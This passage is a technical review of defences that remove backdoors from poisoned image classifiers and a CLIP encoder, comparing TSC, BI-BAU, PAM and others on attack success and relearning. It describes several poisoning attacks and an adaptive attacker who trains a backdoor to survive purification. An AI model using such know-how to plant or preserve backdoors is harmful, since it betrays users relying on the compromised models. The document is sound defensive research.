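Researchers usually reorder neurons to bring networks closer together. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the high loss on straight lines between networks often disappears after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that alignment also improves trained curves, in experiments on three datasets and three architectures. TSC instead begins by reordering neurons to move networks further apart.

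### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

TSC starts from the backdoored model and repeats these steps:

1. **Permute a copy away.** For each layer, find the reordering P that maximizes Σ‖x − Px‖², where x is the layer's output for one image and the sum runs over the clean images. Reorder the copy's neurons in this way and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, so the copy still makes the same predictions.
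2. **Train the first curve.** Join the current model to the permuted copy with a Bézier curve, train it on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. **Realign.** Reorder this network's neurons to match those of the current model as closely as possible.
4. **Train the second curve.** Join the current model to the realigned network, train on clean images again, and take the network at t = 0.4.

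After a brief fine-tuning, the result becomes the current model for the next round. Peng and colleagues use three rounds for ordinary classifiers.

The backdoor weakens mostly along the first curve. Mixing the model with its permuted copy disrupts the model's response to every image, and clean training restores only part of that response. In the SSBA example, the backdoor loss rose sharply along this curve, but the clean loss rose too. The second curve recovers clean accuracy, but it can also bring back some of the backdoor because it starts at the backdoored model, and one round usually isn't enough.

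The permutation makes MCR's mixing step destructive again for a defender who has only one model. It cannot disable a backdoor alone, because the permuted copy responds to the trigger exactly as the original does.

### Results and the 15% threshold

Peng and colleagues tested TSC with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table shows some of their attack success rates (%), and the last column gives clean accuracy before and after TSC. SAU is the shared adversarial unlearning defense discussed earlier.

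| Dataset, attack, poisoning rate | No defense | MCR | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC | Clean accuracy, TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 5% | 88.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 92.6 → 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 5% | 99.6 | 99.0 | 29.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 93.7 → 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended, 1% | 94.9 | 93.1 | 49.4 | 36.2 | 12.5 | 93.8 → 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA, 5% | 94.9 | 92.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 93.3 → 89.4 |
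| CIFAR-10, LC, 5% | 98.3 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 93.3 → 90.0 |
| ImageNet100, BadNets, 1% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 84.6 → 78.1 |
| ImageNet100, Blended, 0.5% | 94.3 | 95.0 | 75.4 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| ImageNet100, LF, 1% | 99.6 | 99.0 | 70.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 83.9 → 78.6 |
| ImageNet100, SSBA, 1% | 99.4 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 84.0 → 79.9 |

TSC was particularly good against backdoors trained into flat minima. Across six CIFAR-10 settings with the backdoors of Pham and colleagues, attack success rates were between 0.2% and 8.9% after TSC, compared with 60% to 89% after FT-SAM. This result, like D3's success against flat backdoors, favors the path explanation over the sharpness explanation.

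Peng and colleagues count a defense as successful when it brings the attack success rate below 15%. TSC met this standard in all 86 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate in their full tables, although in five of them the rate was already below 15% before any defense.

The choice of threshold affects how TSC compares with SAU. In the 36 CIFAR-10 combinations, TSC never exceeded 15%, while SAU did so four times. With a limit of 10%, each method fails five times, and with a limit of 5%, TSC fails 16 times and SAU nine. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers measure the drawbacks of backdoor defenses, uses 5% as its standard for removal. TSC is therefore better described as avoiding large failures than as removing backdoors most completely. These counts don't include the collapses in clean accuracy that SAU sometimes causes.

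TSC's improvement over MCR may come partly from extra training, which the comparison doesn't control for. MCR trained a single curve for 200 epochs, but TSC trained six, each for 200 epochs, and fine-tuned the model between rounds. Running MCR for three rounds with two curves each, without reordering any neurons, would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra training rather than the permutation.

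### Purifying without labels

TSC can use any training loss for its curves, so it also works on image encoders trained without class labels. Peng and colleagues tested it on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The BadEncoder attack makes the encoder represent triggered images like images of the attacker's target class. To purify the encoder, they used about 120,000 captioned images from MS-COCO and reduced TSC to two rounds with t = 0.25.

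On five image classification tasks, the attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to between 0.3% and 5.3%. After mode connectivity repair (MCR), it was still at least 96%.

But TSC damaged some of CLIP's ordinary abilities. When CLIP classified images from text descriptions alone, accuracy rose from 71% to 75% on Pascal VOC, which resembles MS-COCO, but fell from 70% to 42% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result appears only in an appendix, where Peng and colleagues suggest that training on MS-COCO made the model forget features needed to classify other kinds of images.

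### The cost in clean accuracy

TSC lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that began with at least 93%, and by 3 to 9 points for ImageNet100 models that began above 83%.

Some of this loss is unrelated to removing a backdoor. Peng and colleagues also ran TSC on models that never had one, and clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet100. *TARE* recommends this kind of control for every defense, because a drop measured only on a backdoored model combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the method's effect on any model.

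MCR's results suggest caution about subtracting 2.9 points from the ImageNet100 losses and attributing the rest to the backdoor. MCR also lost 2.9 points on the clean ImageNet100 model, but gained about one point on most backdoored models with nearly the same starting accuracy. There is no obvious reason a backdoor would make MCR improve a model, so the two sets of experiments may have differed in some other way.

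TSC appeared to raise clean accuracy on a few backdoored models, in one case from 72.5% to 80.3%, but those models had started with much lower clean accuracy than the others. The *TARE* audit, which examined a different set of defenses, traced similar gains to poorly trained starting models, which fine-tuning would have improved with or without a backdoor.

### An attacker who expects the curve

An attacker who knows about TSC could try to make the backdoor work all along the defender's curve. Peng and colleagues simulated this by permuting a copy of a backdoored model, joining the original and the copy with a curve, and training the curve and both endpoint models on poisoned data. The attacker then releases one of the endpoint models.

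TSC still reduced attack success rates to between 1.6% and 7.3% for eight such attacks on CIFAR-10, and to at most 9.6% on ImageNet100. Loss plots for a BadNets model suggest that this is because the defender's curve passed through weights where the backdoor loss was high, even though that loss was low along the attacker's curve. The two curves can differ because there are many ways to reorder the neurons and the defender trains the curve only on clean images.

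This test is useful, but the attack is probably not the strongest possible. After TSC, the adaptive Blended backdoor had a success rate of 7.3%, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary one, so adapting the attack did not make the backdoor harder to remove. The attacker prepared for one curve, but TSC trains six. A stronger attack could simulate several rounds of the defender's training on clean images and adjust the model so that the backdoor survives them all.

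### What the theorem establishes

Peng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why permuting the copy raises the backdoor loss. Let A, B and C be three well-trained networks, and suppose that on some set of images, B's features are at least as close to A's as C's are in every layer. Under further conditions, the average losses along the two trained curves have upper bounds that satisfy

U(A, B) ≤ U(A, C).

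If A is the backdoored model and C is its permuted copy, the upper bound on the backdoor loss is higher than for a copy with aligned neurons.

A higher upper bound does not imply a higher loss. If one loss is at most 10 and another at most 20, the second could still be smaller. Any number above an upper bound is also an upper bound, so for any two finite losses we can choose bounds that make either one's bound the higher. The theorem is informative only because of the particular bounds its proof constructs.

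The proof begins with the first layer. Let M be the distance between the two end networks' first-layer features for an image x, and let D be the first-layer weights of the curve's bend, meaning the control point minus the average of the ends. At position t, the features have moved away from those of the first end by at most

tM + 2t(1 − t)‖D‖‖x‖.

The proof extends this bound through the remaining layers to bound the loss. Permuting the copy increases M and therefore the bound.

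But the movements from the straight line and the bend can cancel. Suppose t = 0.4 and ‖D‖‖x‖ = 3. For an identical copy, M = 0 and the limit is 1.44. For a permuted copy with M = 4, the limit is 1.6 + 1.44 = 3.04. If the two movements are in opposite directions, though, the permuted copy's features could move by only 1.6 − 1.44 = 0.16, possibly less than the identical copy's, despite the higher limit.

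The theorem also doesn't distinguish clean images from triggered ones, since permuting the copy raises the upper bound for both. TSC works because the backdoor loss rises much more than the clean loss, probably because the curve is trained only on clean images, but the bound doesn't account for the training data. When the adaptive attacker trained a curve on poisoned data, the curve had low backdoor loss even though the attacker had started from a permuted copy.

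Another condition is that the two curves bend by the same amount in every layer. Training does not ensure this, and a curve between misaligned networks may well need a larger bend to keep the clean loss low.

Peng and colleagues' loss plots and attack success rates are therefore much better evidence for TSC than the theorem. Tatro and colleagues had proved a similar theorem about aligned networks and presented it as applying to Bézier curves, but according to Peng and colleagues it covers only straight lines.

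### Has anyone tested relearning?

The TSC experiments include no retuning test in the main text or appendices. The adaptive attack changes the model before purification, so it doesn't show what happens when someone fine-tunes the purified model on a few poisoned images. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites the rapid recovery that Min and colleagues found as a reason to look beyond the attack success rate. The relearning experiment in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* covers two pruning defenses and OrthoPurify, but not TSC.

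It is hard to predict how TSC would do. The first permutation moves the weights a long way, but that distance offers no protection in itself, because reordering neurons doesn't affect how quickly a network learns. The realignment then removes much of the distance, and the second curve starts at the backdoored model, so the final network may be fairly close to the original weights.

The results on Blended are concerning because, after TSC, the purified model still gave 6% to 13% of triggered images the attacker's label. For those images, it had not left the backdoor region. A few poisoned images might be enough to restore the backdoor for the rest.

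However, TSC changes the whole network, whereas FST and D3 directly push only the final layer away from its original weights in ResNet-18 and its variants. If training on clean images rebuilds the early layers without their response to the trigger, TSC's models could resist relearning the backdoor better than their attack success rates suggest.

TSC realigns the neurons in each round, so the straight line from the backdoored model to the final one should be meaningful without reordering them again. Measuring the line's length and the attack success rate along it would show how far past the boundary each round moves the model. Retuning the model after each of the three rounds would show whether the extra distance makes the backdoor harder to relearn.

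## Blind-inversion unlearning and a comparison on harder triggers

Min and colleagues ran their retuning experiments on four attacks. In their 2026 work on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues extended the test to ten, several with triggers that are hard to separate from ordinary image features. Models purified with existing defenses, including path-aware minimization (PAM), easily relearned many of these backdoors. Zhu and colleagues' own defense, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), did much better, but it lowers clean accuracy, and they adjusted its settings to the type of attack. They blame PAM's failures on poor trigger estimates, an explanation that fits only part of their data.

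### Removal as forgetting

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another. Training on a new task often destroys performance on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually try to prevent it, but Zhu and colleagues want to cause it for the backdoor only.

The researchers treat a purified model as if it had learned three tasks in sequence: ordinary classification, the backdoor, and unlearning. A real poisoned model learns the first two together. To justify separating them, they trained a ResNet-18 on the clean task and the BadNets backdoor in both orders, mixing in a few examples of the other task. Both orders gave similar clean accuracy and attack success rates. However, they tested only BadNets, which is probably among the easiest backdoors to separate from ordinary classification.

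Let θ_c, θ_b and θ_u be the weights after the clean, backdoor and unlearning tasks. For a set of images X, the forgetting between the clean model and the purified one is

Δ(X) = Σ ‖f(x; θ_u) − f(x; θ_c)‖².

Complete unlearning means that Δ is zero for both clean and triggered images. The purified model must then give the same outputs as a clean model on both, which is a much stricter requirement than a low attack success rate. A model that replaces the attacker's label with another wrong label, as models often do after shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), would not meet it.

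To find out how a defense could achieve this, Zhu and colleagues treat the network as linear in its weights. Changing the weights by v then changes the output for image x by ∇f(x)·v, where the gradient ∇f(x) stays fixed throughout training. They derive that the unlearning step should point directly opposite to the backdoor step, θ_b − θ_c, to cancel the backdoor, and should be orthogonal to the clean task, so that outputs on clean images stay the same.

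The first of these conditions is not necessary, although they say it is. It describes the most direct way to restore the clean output, but there are others. Suppose the output on triggered images is a + b, and backdoor training moved the weights (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Returning to (0, 0) restores the clean output, but so does moving to (1, −1).

The linear approximation also can't explain why two models with the same outputs on every image might relearn a backdoor at different speeds. If the gradients never change, further training depends only on those gradients and the models' current outputs, so their distance from the backdoored weights would make no difference. Leftover trigger features wouldn't matter either, because the approximation gives every model the same features. The theory is therefore better as a motivation for BI-BAU than as an explanation of why purified models relearn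 so quickly.

### Estimating triggers and weights in turn

Zhu and colleagues turn the two conditions into a requirement for substitute triggered images. The backdoored model should give such an image the attacker's label, and a clean model should still label it correctly. The defender has no clean model, so both the images and the clean weights are unknown. Such problems are called blind inversion, and a standard approach is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating each unknown while holding the other fixed.

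BI-BAU uses the model being purified as a stand-in for the clean one and alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the images.** Starting from a clean image, BI-BAU takes 20 gradient steps and may change each pixel by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. It looks for changes that fool the backdoored model but not the current one. Another term favors changes that shift the image's features along w_b − w, the difference between the backdoored and current final layers.
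2. **Update the weights.** BI-BAU trains the current model to label the clean and changed images correctly, and adds two penalties:

   γ₁ / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ)] + γ₂(θ_b − θ)ᵀF_c(θ_b − θ).

Here θ is the current set of weights. F_u and F_c are Fisher information matrices, which measure how strongly each direction in weight space affects predictions on the changed images and on clean images, respectively. The γ₂ penalty discourages weight changes that would alter predictions on clean images. The γ₁ penalty shrinks as the model moves away from the backdoored weights in directions that matter for the suspected triggers. With γ₁ = 1, this penalty equals 1 at the backdoored weights, 0.5 when the quadratic term reaches 1, and 0.1 when that term reaches 9.

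BI-BAU therefore rewards distance from the backdoored weights, as distance-driven detoxification does, but only in selected directions and with diminishing returns.

BI-BAU searches for image changes that fool the backdoored model but not the other model. This is almost the reverse of SAU's search, which looks for changes that fool both models in the same way. The two models are identical at the start of BI-BAU, so no change can fool only one of them. At this point, in the version for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's label, the published settings cancel 80% of the reward for fooling the backdoored model. The conflict eases as the models become more different.

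An ablation shows which terms prevent relearning. The table gives averages in percent over BadNets, Refool, the input-aware attack and SSBA.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.1 | 5.3 | 65.7 |
| With terms protecting clean accuracy | 87.1 | 10.2 | 74.6 |
| With terms targeting the backdoor | 80.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

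Almost all the resistance comes from the two terms that target the backdoor, which are the feature term in the image search and the γ₁ reward for distance. This gives some support to a version of the path explanation in which the direction of movement matters. But Zhu and colleagues always added the two terms together, so better substitute images could be responsible instead. Testing each term separately would settle this.

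### Retuning on ten attacks

The harder attacks include Refool, which blends a reflection into the image, and Narcissus, which leaves all labels correct and poisons 0.05% of the training set (25 CIFAR-10 images). Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch keep the correct labels on some triggered training images and use weaker triggers in training than at test time.

The table gives attack success rates (%) after retuning on CIFAR-10. RNP is a defense that finds neurons to prune by making the model unlearn and then recover. The BI-BAU columns are for the version that isn't given the attacker's label. All columns are for ResNet-18 except the last, which is for a vision transformer (ViT), a network built on attention instead of convolutions.

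| Attack | Exact purification | BTI-DBF | ANP | RNP | SAU | PAM | BI-BAU | BI-BAU, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 | 88.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 3.6 | 55.0 |
| Blended | 0.0 | 96.5 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 45.2 | 20.0 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| WaNet | 0.1 | 97.7 | 6.9 | 20.7 | 96.1 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| Input-aware | 0.8 | 29.1 | 51.6 | 45.8 | 68.5 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| SSBA | 26.1 | 2.3 | 44.9 | 92.5 | 73.5 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
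| Refool | 70.8 | 88.7 | 75.0 | 27.0 | 88.5 | 82.5 | 11.6 | 26.2 |
| SIG | 0.0 | 92.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 88.1 | 69.6 | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| Narcissus | 2.6 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 54.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0 | 31.0 | 70.9 | 89.8 | 53.9 | 45.6 | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| Average | 10.0 | 68.3 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 77.7 | 45.2 | 12.5 | 19.3 |

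Zhu and colleagues write that retuning raises the attack success rate above 80% in most cases for models purified with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. In this table it does so in 12 of 30 cases. Some of the high rates also don't reflect relearning, because the defense had never disabled the backdoor. Before retuning, the attack success rate was already 83% for BTI-DBF on Blended, 98% for ANP on Narcissus and 55% for PAM on Adap-Blend.

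BI-BAU's average is close to that of exact purification, and the researchers present this as near-complete removal. But two attacks, Refool and SSBA, account for almost all of exact purification's average. On the other eight, exact purification averages 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%.

BI-BAU and SAU produced models with nearly the same backdoor existence coefficients, which are based on similarity to the backdoored model's activations, on BadNets, Blended and WaNet. SAU's models still relearned all three backdoors far more easily, so low similarity doesn't explain BI-BAU's advantage.

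On the vision transformer, a version of BI-BAU that knows the attacker's label had a similar average, 18.5%, but very different results on individual attacks. BadNets fell from 55.0% to 0.8%, while the input-aware attack rose from 10.4% to 47.7%. Zhu and colleagues tested neither exact purification nor any other defense on this network, so these averages are hard to judge.

They repeated the comparison on Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18 and on German traffic signs with VGG19. The table gives average attack success rates (%) after retuning.

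| Defense | Tiny-ImageNet | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 76.0 | 35.5 |
| ANP | 82.0 | 63.5 |
| RNP | 37.9 | 73.3 |
| SAU | 85.5 | 45.6 |
| PAM | 64.6 | 31.9 |
| BI-BAU, label unknown | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| BI-BAU, label known | 13.5 | 11.3 |

Without the attacker's label, BI-BAU failed on Tiny-ImageNet against SIG and Narcissus, which had attack success rates of 96.7% and 66.7%. PAM was vulnerable to different attacks on different datasets. It resisted BadNets almost completely on both Tiny-ImageNet and traffic signs, but WaNet returned to 98% on Tiny-ImageNet and the input-aware attack returned to 79% on traffic signs. Only Refool and SIG exceeded 50% against PAM on all three datasets.

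Two details make the comparison less certain. Zhu and colleagues report that the clean part of the retuning set was 0.02% of the training data, or ten CIFAR-10 images, while Min and colleagues used about a thousand. The 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%, but if it is correct, five BadNets images made up a third of the retuning set, which might explain why PAM did so much worse on BadNets than in the original experiments. The tables also don't include a clean model, so they don't show whether this amount of retuning could plant a new backdoor.

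The other problem is that BI-BAU's settings depended on the attack, so a defender wouldn't know which ones to choose. For Refool, SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks, the researchers reduced γ₂ to a hundredth of its usual value, raised the learning rate fivefold, and changed the balance between imitating a trigger and preserving the image's ordinary features.

### Orthogonality and linearity

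Zhu and colleagues describe PAM's hardest cases as attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The terms come from *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, in which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured both properties for 14 attacks.

Orthogonality is the angle between two gradients of the loss, one averaged over a batch of triggered images and the other over a batch of clean ones. An angle of 90° means a small training step on one kind of image doesn't affect the loss on the other. In large networks, the researchers count about 70° as orthogonal.

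Linearity measures how linearly the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to changes in their inputs. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to these inputs and fit a linear regression that predicts the change in output at each layer. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation it explains, so 1 means a perfectly linear response.

They prove, for the linear approximation, that clean training leaves the outputs on triggered images unchanged if its weight updates are exactly orthogonal to the backdoor's gradients. This could explain why backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean images. It also suggests that the most orthogonal backdoors should be the hardest to remove with clean data, but their experiments often show the opposite. Neural attention distillation, which uses a copy of the model fine-tuned on clean images as a teacher, reduced BadNets to 0.9% but left Refool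 at 99%. Their explanation is that an orthogonal backdoor occupies a more separate part of the network, which a defense can change without disturbing the rest.

The table combines their measurements on CIFAR-10 with PAM's retuning results on the same dataset. The two groups trained their own models.

| Attack | Angle | Linearity | ASR after PAM and retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 58.1 |
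| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 69.6 |
| Input-aware | 70.7° | 0.99 | 9.6 |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 19.4 |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 82.5 |

Neither orthogonality nor linearity predicts PAM's results well. BadNets has the largest angle and is almost perfectly linear, yet PAM's model relearned it more easily than it relearned WaNet, which scores low on both. Zhu and colleagues describe SIG as having low orthogonality, but its angle is above 70°, and only its linearity is low. Zhang and colleagues did not measure Narcissus.

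### Are poor trigger estimates to blame?

Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to BTI-DBF, which can miss triggers that share features with ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues expect triggers to be easier to reconstruct when the backdoor is linear, but all three inversion methods they tested missed the highly linear input-aware attack on CIFAR-10.

The path explanation could still hold if poor substitute images cause PAM to stop too early. PAM's models would then relearn the backdoor because they had not moved far enough past the boundary, as the explanation predicts.

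However, the estimates were good enough to disable the real triggers. Before retuning, PAM had reduced the success rate to 6.7% for Refool, 4.0% for SIG and 0% for Narcissus. The paper's main example of BTI-DBF failing also seems to be a mistake. The text reports that Narcissus had a success rate of 80.9% with BTI-DBF, but the results table lists that figure under Neural Cleanse, an older inversion method, and lists 1.4% for BTI-DBF.

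Refool is a more serious problem for the argument. Exact purification trains on the real trigger, yet its CIFAR-10 model returned to 70.8% after retuning, while BI-BAU's model, trained without the real trigger, stayed at 11.6%. For this attack, at least, an accurate trigger was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep the backdoor from returning.

Blaming the estimate also makes the path explanation harder to test, because a poor estimate could explain away almost any failure of PAM. A direct test would be to run PAM with the real Refool, SIG and Narcissus triggers. If its models then resisted relearning, the estimates probably caused the failures. If they still relearned the backdoors despite a long step toward the backdoored weights, that would be evidence against the path explanation. Plotting the attack success rate along the line to the backdoored model would help too, since the explanation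 predicts that these backdoors return unusually early on PAM's path.

### What purification costs a clean model

BI-BAU lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.3% to 84.2%, while PAM lowered it to 83.1% and exact purification to 87.4%. Zhu and colleagues also strengthened the two adaptive attacks by training the model so that triggered images had features close to those of the target class. Against these stronger attacks, BI-BAU still kept the success rate after retuning below 9%, but clean accuracy fell much more, from about 92% to 75%.

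As with Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, some of these losses might be unrelated to the backdoor. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that most don't discuss what the defense does when there is no backdoor. They recommend reporting clean accuracy for that case.

The *TARE* audit by Xu and colleagues measures this with a twin of the backdoored model, trained with the same recipe and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The audit applies the same defense to both models. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, seven of eight defenses lowered the twin's accuracy, from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 points for I-BAU. The eighth, which trains a model to unlearn suspicious images, destroyed most of the twins.

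For SAU and I-BAU, the twin lost more accuracy than the poisoned model. This can happen because the poisoned models started about two points lower. If a defense brings every model to 90%, a twin that starts at 94% loses four points and a poisoned model that starts at 92% loses two. With fine-tuning, however, the poisoned model lost 2.10 points and the twin lost almost none.

Choosing a defense's settings with knowledge of the attack can hide part of the loss it causes. When Xu and colleagues chose ANP's pruning threshold without looking at the attack success rate, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. BI-BAU would need a similar check, with settings fixed before anyone knows whether the model has a backdoor.

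Average accuracy can also hide large losses in a few classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports that D3 raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points on a CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor, while accuracy on one class fell by about 25 points. After ANP on a BadNets model, overall accuracy fell by 1.9 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52.

That last result may be relevant to relearning. If a purified model has become less likely to assign the attacker's label to any image, its attack success rate will fall even if it still detects the trigger. The clean images in the retuning set would then train it to assign that label again, which could help the backdoor return. Comparing target-class accuracy before and after retuning would show whether this happens.

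A purified twin could also provide the missing control for the retuning test, as long as it had not been exposed to any poisoned images. Ten poisoned images are harmless when measuring clean accuracy, but the retuning test uses as few as one, so prior exposure to ten could make it easier for the twin to learn the backdoor.
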